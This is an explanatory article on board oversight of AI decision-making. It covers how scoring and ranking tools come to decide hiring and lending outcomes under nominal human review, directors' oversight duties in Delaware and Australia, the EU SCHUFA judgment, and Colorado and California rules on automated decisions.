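# Board Questions on AI Decision Authority, Fundamental Rights and Human Oversight

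## What boards delegate to AI systems and why they ask about it

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to help decide whom they hire, insure, lend to, pay or investigate, and sometimes the system's output is the final decision. The organisation's directors are accountable for the result in both cases. In board questions on AI decision authority, directors ask management where AI systems now make decisions, which of those systems affect fundamental rights or groups protected by discrimination law, and whether the people who are supposed to review the decisions actually do.

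### Boards, managers and ordinary delegation

A board of directors sets an organisation's purpose and strategy and supervises its management, meaning the chief executive and the managers below. The Chartered Governance Institute, in *Matters reserved for the board*, describes an effective board as one that "controls the business but delegates day to day responsibility" to the executives. Many directors hold no management post and learn most of what they know about the organisation from the managers they supervise, so their knowledge depends heavily on the questions they ask.

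Delegated authority is the power to decide or act for an organisation, within stated limits, that its board or management has given to someone or something else. Organisations ordinarily record it in writing. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the UK's governance code for listed companies, advises boards in its *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) to keep a formal schedule of the matters that they alone decide, so that everyone can see where responsibility lies. Under the British publisher Future plc's *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2025), the board approves its committees' terms of reference, receives their reports, and decides how the chairman, the chief executive and the other executive directors divide their responsibilities, preferably in writing. Wikimedia UK's *Matters reserved for the Board* lists the charity's board matters in one column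 and the chief executive's responsibilities in the next. In the Chartered Governance Institute's own *Schedule of matters*, a "scheme of delegation" states the authority of the chief executive and executive directors as financial limits, and standing committees must report back to the board.

Suppose a bank's board lets the chief executive approve loans up to £5 million, and the chief executive lets branch managers approve them up to £200,000. At each step, somebody chose to hand over the power, wrote down a limit and expects a report. When a loan goes bad, a director can trace the approval to a person and ask whether they stayed within their limit.

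### How an AI system gains authority that nobody granted

Authority can also pass to an AI system without any of those steps. For example, a lender buys a credit-scoring tool, and at first its loan officers read the score along with the rest of the file. Then applications pile up, and a team manager tells the officers to spend their time on the middling scores and refuse every application under 550 without opening it. The cut-off now decides those cases, but nobody amended the scheme of delegation, and the tool cost too little to need the board's approval. Limits set in pounds catch large loans and expensive contracts, but not ten thousand small refusals whose individual cost the lender would not notice.

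The law can even treat the decision as made outside the lender. In *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision (Baum and Laux, 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*).

AI can influence a company's decisions even if the company has not bought a scoring tool. Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025), in *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide for the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), warn of "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees adopt outside the procurement process, and of AI features activated on existing platforms without governance oversight. The Institute of Directors' *AI Governance in the Boardroom*, a UK paper from 2025, adds that a company that uses no AI may still make decisions that a supplier's or partner's AI has shaped.

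British finance gives a rough idea of how much authority firms believe they have handed over. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, 105 firms answered detailed questions about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking actions themselves, such as sending messages or changing records. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results:

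- 80% of the firms used agents for decision support, where the output is one input to a decision that a person really makes.
- 46% let agents act within predefined rules.
- 22% let them act but required human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time.

These are the firms' own descriptions, and "decision support" most needs checking, because the lender with the cut-off would have used that term too. The survey's 2024 round counted uses of AI instead of firms. It found some automated decision-making in 55% of uses and full autonomy in 2%, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. Because the two rounds counted different things, the matching 2% figures can't show whether full autonomy became more or less common.

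Third parties provided 53% of the systems that firms in the 2026 survey rated highly material. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). A firm that lacks this understanding may be applying a cut-off that none of its own staff can explain.

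### Degrees of human involvement

A person can relate to an AI system's output in four ways, which are easiest to tell apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Weighs the output with other information, then decides | There is no decision |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each output | The output has no effect |
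| Monitoring | Watches the system and can stop or change an output | The output takes effect |
| No involvement | Nothing at the time, though someone may read the logs later | The output takes effect |

The important distinction is between approval and monitoring. Baum and Laux call a person a "gate" if every output needs their contribution, and a "switch" if they can intervene in a process that otherwise runs by itself. They point out that older scales of automation treat this distinction as just one more step. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If half the staff are ill, a process that requires approval builds up a queue of cases, while a monitored process keeps issuing decisions that nobody checks.

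Reading logs afterwards is an even weaker form of control. Reviewers can correct how the system treats later applicants, but an earlier refusal stands unless somebody reopens the case.

The table does not rank arrangements from safe to dangerous. Someone who clicks "approve" on every output without judging any of them is a gate, but Baum and Laux deny that this amounts to oversight. A trained monitor with the time and means to step in may protect people better. The same system can also fall under several rows. In their example of a self-driving car, the human confirms each lane change, can override the choice of route, and has no chance to intervene in emergency braking. An organisation therefore has to record the arrangement for each kind of outcome, because filing each AI system under a single row will misdescribe some of them.

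### Rights, protected groups and review

Only consequential decisions need this much attention from a board. These are decisions that have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as decisions about a job, loan, home, benefit or treatment. Each law has its own wording and its own list of these decisions.

A protected characteristic (in US law, a protected class) is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age, disability or religion. Fundamental rights are a wider category of basic legal rights, such as privacy, equal treatment, fair procedure and social protection, which are set out in constitutions, treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The two overlap only on equal treatment. A fraud detector that searches every claimant's private messages may violate everyone's privacy even though it treats all groups alike, and a board that asks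 only about discrimination would miss this.

Meaningful human review is review by a person who has the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them. The last condition matters because an organisation can meet the other four and still have reviewers who approve everything without scrutiny. Review is nominal when a person is formally assigned to it but in practice passes on the system's output. A decision reviewed this way can count as solely automated even though a person approved it, but the legal tests differ from one law to another.

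EU law also distinguishes the provider of an AI system from its deployer. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses the system in its work. Most boards govern deployers, such as the lender above and the employer in the next example.

### Why the three lines of questioning depend on each other

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an employer buys a tool to score CVs. It receives 2,000 applications from men and 2,000 from women. Hiring managers interview everyone who scores 70 or more, the software's default threshold, and a recruiter confirms the rejection of everyone else.

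| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Scored 70 or more | 400 | 200 |
| Hired | 24 | 12 |

A director asks whether AI decides whom the company hires, and management answers that the hiring managers do. That is true only for the 600 applicants they interview, because the other 3,400 never reach a hiring manager.

Next the director asks whether hiring treats men and women equally. If everyone in the room believes that the hiring managers make the decision, they will naturally check the managers' record and find that they hired 6% of the men they saw and 6% of the women. The gap is at the threshold, which 20% of men passed but only 10% of women. That gap would not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, but it would call for an explanation, and nobody will look for one while the company mistakenly believes that the managers make the decision.

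A recruiter reviews every rejection, as management might point out, but clears all 3,400 in two hours, about two seconds each, on a screen that shows a name and a score. Because this review is nominal, the tool has in effect rejected 3,400 people, which changes the answer to the director's opening question. Nominal review also removes the safeguard that might have caught the gap between men and women. Better review would not be enough on its own, because a careful recruiter who reads one CV at a time can correct individual mistakes and still never see that women fail at a higher rate, a pattern that appears only in the totals.

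### What the published question lists ask

Several bodies publish questions for directors on AI, and the imaginary employer is a fair test of them.

The FRC's guidance has the most general version of the question, suggesting that boards ask whether they are aware of the emerging technologies the company uses and whether its supply chain uses them. NACD's *AI and Board Governance* (2023) is closer to the employer's case. It notes that many human resources departments already screen candidates with AI, and advises boards to find out how far their own does so. The employer would answer that AI scores every application, but the board would still not know what the AI has the authority to decide.

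NACD's later guide, by Sandlin and colleagues, advises directors to request a map of the AI tools in use, the data those tools can reach and how the company governs them. It recommends that the inventory include AI features activated on existing platforms, which would help directors notice when AI gains authority unannounced. But its proposed indicators of AI risk are the number of third-party tools, the number of unsanctioned tools found in audits, total spending on third-party AI and the share of the AI budget that goes to the three largest vendors. For the employer, these indicators would show one approved tool and modest spending, but none of its 3,400 rejections.

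The Institute of Directors covers more of these issues. Its checklists ask whether the organisation has a real-time inventory of AI systems, including those inside suppliers' tools, whether high-stakes systems have a "human-in-the-loop process", and whether frontline users have the tools and time to challenge AI outputs. It also recommends bias audits and equality impact assessments in high-risk settings. But management can answer most of the checklist questions with a simple yes. The institute's glossary describes human-in-the-loop as a person being "still part of the decision-making", so the recruiter with two seconds per applicant would meet the definition.

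In a March 2026 article in the magazine of ACCA, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, James Walker and Charlotte Fallon Smith suggest that boards ask how many AI decisions the organisation makes each day, how many of them receive human review, and what happens when the reviewers run out of capacity. They warn that some organisations document oversight that looks credible on paper but fails in operation. An employer whose recruiter reviews every AI rejection but has never reversed one could still report full review and no capacity problems. That employer would have more trouble with their sharper question, which is when a system's control metrics last showed a problem and how the organisation found out. The article contains no question about protected groups.

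Corporate Board Member's *AI Trust Is A Board-Level Issue* starts from decisions rather than tools and proposes a continually updated inventory of the systems that act or materially shape an outcome. The inventory lists the decision each system makes, the people it can affect and the executive accountable for it. Management then ranks the decisions by how reversible they are and whether they could affect someone's money, health or legal standing. This process would probably have brought the CV tool to the board's attention. Its questions also cover who can stop a system and how quickly, but not whether people genuinely review individual decisions.

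To see the problem, a director of this employer would need to know what share of men and what share of women passed the threshold, how long the recruiter spent on each rejection, and how many rejections the recruiter reversed. None of the questions above covers these figures, though the employer could probably get most of them from its recruitment records.

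## When directors have a legal duty to ask

Company law gives directors broad duties to supervise the business but has no general rule about recruiters or CV scores. Whether those duties require directors to ask for such figures depends on where the company is incorporated and what the directors already know. A Delaware director is personally liable for poor oversight only if it amounts to bad faith, whereas an Australian director can be liable for carelessness.

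### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to corporate counsel Patrick Meson in the *D&O Diary*. Their directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, and which duty a director breaches can determine whether they pay damages personally. Delaware companies routinely include a charter clause that protects directors from liability for breaches of care. The clause does not cover breaches of loyalty, and since *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) the courts have treated failures of oversight as breaches of loyalty.

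Directors' duty of oversight is known as the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. Shareholders can allege a breach in two ways, which Judge Morgan Zurn restated in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). In a no-system claim, they allege that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting a risk to the board. In a red-flag claim, they allege that the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring a report that the company was breaking the law.

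Both claims require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness, is not enough. Suppose the directors of a lender receive a monthly report on its credit-scoring tool, skim it, and miss a table showing that the tool probably breaks discrimination law. They were careless but are not liable under *Caremark*. They could be liable if they had understood the table and deliberately let the loan refusals continue. William Allen, the judge who decided *Caremark*, called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, as Meredith Ervine recalls in *Duty of Oversight* (2026).

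Procedural rules make the claim even harder to pursue. It belongs to the company, so shareholders who want to bring it must normally first ask the board to sue. A court excuses them from asking only if at least half the board could not consider the request impartially, typically because those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Shareholders therefore have to show a strong case before any witness testifies. They build it largely from board papers and minutes, which Delaware law lets them request from the company, as the Boeing shareholders did.

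### Risks that a board must monitor itself

Courts give boards wide freedom to design their own reporting systems, but less freedom when a risk is "mission critical", meaning central to the company's business or its legal compliance. The leading case is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people, and a shareholder sued the board for failing to oversee food safety. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the subject. As Meson explains, Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed even though nobody had shown that the directors received a specific warning and ignored it. Managers could tell the board about food safety when they saw fit, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for the board's own system.

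In 2021 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board, too, had no committee responsible for safety and received no regular safety reports. Under a settlement, the company received $237.5 million and had to create a board safety committee.

A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can still lose at trial. The Blue Bell trial did not end until March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a victory for the directors as highly probable, though their testimony about how problems reached the board had met with skepticism from the court.

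In *McDonald's* (2023), the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight, within their own areas of responsibility. Meson infers that this duty requires a general counsel who approves a supplier's contract to supervise what the supplier does, and a compliance chief who certifies a monitoring programme to verify that it works. For AI, the officers' duty may matter more than the directors', because a head of lending or recruitment is far more likely than a director to know that a cut-off score has started to determine the outcome of cases.

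Oversight claims can concern how people are treated as well as whether products are safe. In a 2026 ruling on eXp World Holdings, the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed claims that directors and officers had failed to respond in good faith to red flags of workplace sexual misconduct (Akin Gump, *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*, 2026).

### Whether AI is already mission critical

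Meson argues that the obligation of board-level oversight "almost certainly applies" to companies that use AI for credit decisions, hiring, insurance underwriting or money-laundering checks. His test is whether the system bears materially on a risk at the core of the company's business or legal compliance, so the mere possibility of a harmful output is not enough.

The lender's scoring tool passes that test easily, because lending is its whole business and discrimination law limits whom it may refuse. The CV tool is a harder case because the answer depends on the employer. A staffing agency could hardly deny that screening candidates is central to its business, but a furniture maker could reject applicants unlawfully for years and still plausibly argue that hiring was never mission critical. Meson's list does not separate the two.

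*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, finds no clear standard in the cases for what counts as mission critical. It suggests that AI might have to qualify as an "extreme hypothetical". The phrase comes from a 2022 ruling about SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had breached. Delaware judges distinguish legal compliance from ordinary business risk, and the SolarWinds judge noted that no Delaware court had ever imposed oversight liability for business risk alone. He could imagine a court doing so only in an extreme case.

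Decisions about people rarely need that argument. Courts will leave it to the directors to deal with a scoring tool that approves too many bad loans, but a lender whose tool unlawfully refuses applicants because of their race is breaking a law that predates the tool. Questions about protected groups therefore have a firmer basis in directors' duty of oversight than questions about whether the AI is good value or even accurate.

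The main objection to Meson's view is that oversight claims seldom succeed, even when nobody doubts that the risk is mission critical. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 in flight. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and had neither replaced them nor recorded the removal. Shareholders sued again, alleging that the board had ignored "dozens of red flags" about defective parts, missing records and repeated repairs. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026.

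By then Boeing's board looked very different from the one that had settled. It discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The reports it received described many manufacturing problems and what management was doing about them. Zurn held that none of these reports had put the directors on notice of continuing violations of law or of a serious threat to the company. Ervine's article adds that a red flag must be "sufficiently similar" to the harm that follows. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, suggests that the ruling made these claims harder to bring.

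Under that standard, a warning on a board slide that AI "carries a risk of bias" would probably not be a red flag, but a report that the company's own tool passes women at half the rate of men would come much closer.

In September 2025, however, the Court of Chancery allowed a no-system claim to proceed against former directors of Teligent, a bankrupt drug company. The directors allegedly had no committee for compliance with the US drug regulator's rules and no procedure that required managers to report problems. According to *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (Bonadurer, 2026), the court repeated that a system is inadequate if managers decide whether and when to tell the board. The court also let claims proceed against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, but not against the finance chief, whose job did not cover drug regulation.

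Teligent is weaker support for Meson than it looks, because the plaintiff had to meet a much lower standard than the Boeing shareholders did. The company itself was suing, through an administrator appointed in its bankruptcy, so it did not have to show that the board was unable to judge the matter impartially, and its allegations only had to be reasonably conceivable.

The ruling implies that directors who avoid asking about AI may still face liability. A board that knows nothing cannot consciously ignore a warning, and the court dismissed the red-flag claim at Teligent because the board seemed not to have grasped what the regulator's warnings meant. But the same facts supported the no-system claim. Boeing's directors, who asked for and received a great deal of bad news, were in a stronger position than Teligent's.

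No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The nearest case concerned the use of customer data rather than a decision made by an AI system. Shareholders of a telecommunications company alleged that its board had failed to stop the parent company from centralising customer data to train AI. The court dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not shown that asking the board to act would be futile (Law360, 2024).

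In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Pierluigi Matera takes a position between the two camps. He expects the evidence of bad faith to change, but not the test for it. He focuses mostly on companies that use AI to detect problems such as fraud or regulatory breaches, because the AI then influences which warnings reach the board. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that the system never produced, but they can notice signs that the system is failing. Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* gives examples such as alert rates that stay oddly steady, or results that diverge from what regulators and whistleblowers report. A lender's board might see a dashboard that shows no unfair treatment while complaints from one group of customers keep rising. If the directors understood the conflict and did nothing, their inaction could support a red-flag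 claim.

On the best reading of the cases, whether AI is mission critical for a typical company depends on the decision the AI makes. The lender's directors should assume they need regular reports on how the scoring tool treats applicants. The furniture maker's directors have good reasons to ask about their CV tool, including the discrimination claims the company could face, but their risk of personal liability in Delaware is remote.

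### The Star Entertainment case in Australia

Australian directors face a stricter rule. Section 180 of the Corporations Act requires them to act with the care and diligence that a reasonable person would exercise in the same position. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the regulator, can enforce this duty in court without proving bad faith. In *ASIC v Bekier*, it sued eleven directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment.

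Star Entertainment did billions of dollars of business with Suncity, a "junket" that brought high-spending gamblers to its casinos, despite reports that Suncity had criminal links. Star also let customers fund gambling with China UnionPay cards, which the card company prohibited, and made misleading statements to its bank about this. In March 2026 the Federal Court found that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the general counsel, Paula Martin, had breached their duties. Bekier's failures included mishandling a KPMG report on weaknesses in Star's money-laundering controls, and neither he nor Martin properly told the board about the card problem. The court dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors (ASIC, *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, 2026).

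The non-executives won mainly because the law let them rely on management to bring serious risks to the board unless they had reason to doubt management's honesty or competence. Bekier and Martin had not brought those risks to the board. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* notes that some of the relevant information appeared in board papers, but sometimes in an appendix or in an understated form. Also, the more convincingly ASIC showed that the executives had failed to inform the board, the harder it became to blame the board for missing the risks.

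Justice Michael Lee also rejected ASIC's claim that a reasonable director would have made further enquiries, discovered more, and acted on the discovery. He found this illogical, according to Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board*. The answer to a question cannot show that a reasonable director would have asked it. A court has to start from what the directors knew, or ought to have known, at the time.

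If an investigator found that a recruiter had cleared 3,400 rejections in two hours, on Lee's reasoning that fact alone could not prove that the directors should have asked about the recruiter. The investigator would need to show that the directors had already received some prompt to ask, such as a complaint from an applicant or a paper mentioning that software scored every CV. Directors therefore have practical reasons to ask more than the law requires, because the questions most likely to expose a hidden problem are often ones that nothing has yet prompted.

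In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (2026), Lee warned against reading the directors' victory as an endorsement of the board's culture or practices. He explained that he had dismissed the claims on the case that ASIC chose to plead. Insurance Business' *Court ruling tests boundaries of board oversight and management duties* quotes his view that directors' duties could require "a willingness to interrogate, to probe" and to challenge. Ashurst reports that he found little sign in the minutes of directors asking managers difficult questions. The thin minutes helped the non-executives, who chose not to testify, because ASIC could not establish what they had known or discussed. The law firm A&O Shearman calls this a precarious basis for a defence.

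In June 2026 Lee penalised the executives, ordering Bekier to pay A$700,000 and Martin to pay A$400,000. He barred Bekier from managing companies for six years and Martin for seven. Both filed appeals on July 14, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). ASIC did not appeal against the non-executives' acquittal.

Bekier relied on the business judgment rule, which protects directors who make an informed decision in good faith, even if it turns out badly. His defence failed because Lee found no evidence that he had consciously decided anything about Suncity. The same problem could easily arise when an AI system gains authority through a busy manager's instruction or a default setting, because there may be no decision to defend. An executive who knows that a "decision support" tool actually refuses applicants on its own, and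 lets the board believe otherwise, would also be in a position much like Bekier's. Both points are inferences, since the case concerned a casino rather than AI.

### Directors who let AI read the board papers

Star's board papers ran to hundreds of pages and sometimes arrived minutes before a meeting. The directors argued that nobody could reasonably have read them all. Lee was unsympathetic, because a board can and must control what it receives, but he suggested that AI could help with the volume. Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *The role of AI in corporate governance* as the first in Australia to consider how directors use AI.

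Lee thought it naive to deny that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings. He wanted boards to discuss the practice openly and adopt formal policies, so that any use is "controlled and transparent". AICD's *AI and board reporting* quotes his insistence that directors still have to analyse and understand the information themselves. These remarks are more guidance than precedent, because none of the findings against the Star defendants depended on them.

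A board that asks about AI may still miss important facts if it relies on AI summaries. At Star, important facts sat in appendices, and an AI summary might have brought them forward or cut them, depending on its quality. If management uses AI to condense a report on the lender's refusals, and a director uses AI to condense it again, the one line about the cut-off score could be lost without anyone intending to hide it. A director can reduce this risk by asking whether AI helped to prepare a paper, and by reading the original of any paper about decisions that affect people's rights.

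### The EU AI Act and financial supervisors

The EU's AI Act puts its obligations on companies, including a duty on deployers to have people oversee high-risk systems, and does not regulate directors directly. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that the Act nevertheless changes what a court can expect of an informed board.

Montagnani and Passador start from the premise that courts defer to directors because a business decision reflects the directors' own judgment. That reason weakens if an opaque system in effect made the decision. The Act requires companies to assess risks in advance, keep records and arrange human oversight. Directors who authorise or rely on AI will find it harder to claim that they exercised judgment if they ignored these requirements. Montagnani and Passador do not propose new duties for directors, and they are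 arguing for how courts should reason rather than describing what courts have held.

They also warn that the Act's own methods may lead companies to treat documentation as oversight, so that a board approves a well-organised file without learning how the system is used.

American financial regulators come closer to explicitly giving the board a role. According to Meson, the banking agencies apply their model risk guidance, SR 11-7, to AI, and expect documented validation, independent review and "board-level visibility for critical models". In February 2026 the US Treasury released an AI risk framework for financial services, developed with more than a hundred institutions. It has 230 control objectives and describes for examiners what effective evidence for them looks like. As Meson describes them, these documents set expectations for the institution and do not create personal duties for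 each director. But a bank's directors can use them to request the latest independent validation of the credit model and the evidence that management would show an examiner to demonstrate that its controls work.

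## Finding the decisions that AI systems already make

A validation report can show that a bank's credit model predicts defaults accurately without showing which applicants the bank refuses on the score alone. Inventories of AI tools may also fail to show which decisions the tools affect. They typically give each product's name, supplier, owner and purpose, but the purpose is often a phrase such as "supports recruitment", written when the company bought the product. A decision register lists the decisions that AI systems make or shape, with the owner, limits and people affected for each.

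### How a ranking rejects 850 people

Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs. A tool ranks them, and the hiring managers open the top 150 applications, hire ten people and reject the other 140. The company's tool inventory describes the product as decision support, which is accurate for the 150 applicants the managers considered. Nobody opens the remaining 850 applications, so the ranking alone determines about 86% of the 990 rejections.

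The tool determined which applications the managers opened, even though the managers chose to stop at 150. Management might object that a ranking rejects nobody, but the managers have no opinion of the applicant in 151st place and would have read her CV if the tool had ranked her one place higher.

Anyone who wants to explain the 850 rejections, or check them for discrimination, has to examine the ranking, because the managers' notes contain nothing about those applicants. The number of rejections doesn't mean the ranking was bad. There were only ten jobs for 1,000 applicants, and the managers might have rejected nearly all of the 850 themselves.

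### What goes into the register

The inventory of decisions that Corporate Board Member proposes is a good start, but to find hidden delegation a company also needs to record what happens if nobody acts, and which cut-off applies. An entry for the hiring example might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which applicants a hiring manager considers |
| System's output | A score from 0 to 100, and a rank |
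| If nobody acts | The applicant receives a rejection when the vacancy closes |
| Cut-off, and who can change it | Top 150; any recruitment team leader, without approval |
| Volume | 1,000 applications per round, of which 850 stay unopened |
| People affected | External job applicants |
| Reversibility | Low, because the company fills the jobs within weeks |
| Accountable executive | The human resources director, by name |
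| Supplier | The software company, which also sets the default settings |

The wording of the first field matters because if the entry said "recruitment", management could truthfully add that people make the decision. One tool may also need several entries, since the same software might reject most internship applicants but only sort the list for a senior post, where a manager reads every CV.

The accountable executive has to be a person. Corporate Board Member rules out "the AI team" and governance councils as answers, and suggests that directors treat any hesitation in naming the executive as a finding.

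A company that builds its register from its list of tools will miss any tool that isn't on the list. It can avoid this by starting with last year's rejection emails, refusal letters, price increases and suspended payments, and tracing what produced each one. Which of those decisions the law treats as high-risk is a separate question.

### Tracing one decision from input to effect

Managers fill in the register, so somebody outside their team should check it against real cases. The checker picks a rejected applicant at random and follows her application through the system's logs. For an applicant in 412th place, the trace might run as follows:

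1. On March 3 she submits a form and a CV.
2. The supplier's software extracts her qualifications and work history.
3. On March 9 applications close, and the tool gives her a score of 61 and ranks her 412th.
4. Between March 10 and 14, managers open the top 150 applications.
5. On March 17 the recruitment system closes the vacancy and marks every unopened application "not progressed".
6. On March 18 the system emails her a rejection.

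At each step, the checker asks whether anything later in the process has ever changed the outcome for someone in the applicant's position. The process allowed a manager to open her application until March 17. But if the logs show that no manager opened an application ranked below 150th in the past year, her outcome was in practice settled on March 9, at step 3. If managers had opened 60 of these lower-ranked applications and interviewed five of the applicants, the company would have some evidence that her outcome was still open after March 9.

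Safeguards after that point cannot help her. The company might train its interviewers to avoid bias and require two managers to approve every hire, but she never reaches either stage. If the software at step 2 misread her ten years of experience as ten months, nobody will notice.

### The *SCHUFA* judgment

Sometimes tracing a decision leads outside the company. A German lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by assigning them to groups with similar characteristics and looking at how those groups behaved.

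OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose the factors it used and their weights, claiming they were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to intervene. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

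The case turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. In principle it prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges found that SCHUFA's score met each condition:

- The word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
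- SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling, which nobody disputed.
- The effect on the person was significant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" if the score was too low.

The score was therefore itself the automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, because it hadn't made the decision. The bank would have made the decision but could not explain the score, because lenders generally don't have that information. Two companies could then split a decision so that neither could be made to explain it.

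The judgment did not ban credit scoring. The GDPR allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. That court had already expressed doubts because the German provision regulated how scores were used but not how they were produced.

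A commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) found it less clear that a score can be a decision at all. It pointed out that the CJEU had relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. If the answer depends on that behavior, the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only an input when another does, and the agency could not tell which from its own model.

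A lender's directors can tell whether the score determines lending decisions from the number of low-scoring applicants who received a loan anyway. If the lender approved 3 out of 2,000 such applicants, the score determined the outcome, whatever other information the loan officers had. The judgment sets no percentage, so the position of a lender that approved 300 would be less certain.

The reasoning may extend well beyond credit, and Felz, Nauwelaerts and Portnoy (2024) reported in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* that European regulators had already indicated this. According to Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*, the UK's data protection regulator also proposed, in draft guidance, defining "decision" broadly enough to include conclusions that only influence later actions.

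### Colorado's "materially influence" test

The Colorado General Assembly set a lower threshold in *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the options. Trivial and clerical uses do not count. The technology can be simple. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that software that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range would qualify.

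The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the rule on how large a factor an AI system's output must be for the law to apply. Under the first, only a factor with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact falls outside the law. Under the second, an output can fall outside it if other information played a significantly larger role. If a loan officer gives the credit score a fifth of the weight and income records the rest, the law would cover the decision under the first version but perhaps not under the second.

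Both versions presume material influence if a rank or threshold filters what the decision-maker sees and the outcome matches that rank or threshold. The case of the 850 applicants closely fits this description. Under the second version, the employer could rebut the presumption with evidence that a knowledgeable person with authority over the decision had independently reviewed substantial other information, but nobody reviewed anything about these applicants.

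The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the second version but opposes the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says that the state's October draft adopted the second version and kept the presumption. He objects that the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool. He is right that agreement alone proves little, since careful and careless reviewers will both often agree with an accurate tool. But the employer can rebut the presumption and holds the evidence, whereas a rejected applicant has no way to find out whether anyone opened her file.

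Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude simple cut-offs that people set in advance, because these involve no discretion. That argument works best for a rule like a minimum exam grade, which a manager chose and can explain and defend. With a cut-off on an AI score, the manager chooses the number but may not know what the score measures. A register should include both kinds, since an applicant who falls just below either cut-off is rejected.

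California's rules, which take effect on the same day, are narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and only businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue. Applied to the hiring example, the three tests would probably give these results:

| Test | The 850 unopened applications | An applicant whom a manager rejects after reading the CV and holding an interview |
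|---|---|---|
| EU, after *SCHUFA* | Covered | Not covered, unless managers nearly always follow the rank |
| Colorado | Covered | Depends on how much the rank counted |
| California | Covered | Not covered, if the manager understands the rank, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the outcome |

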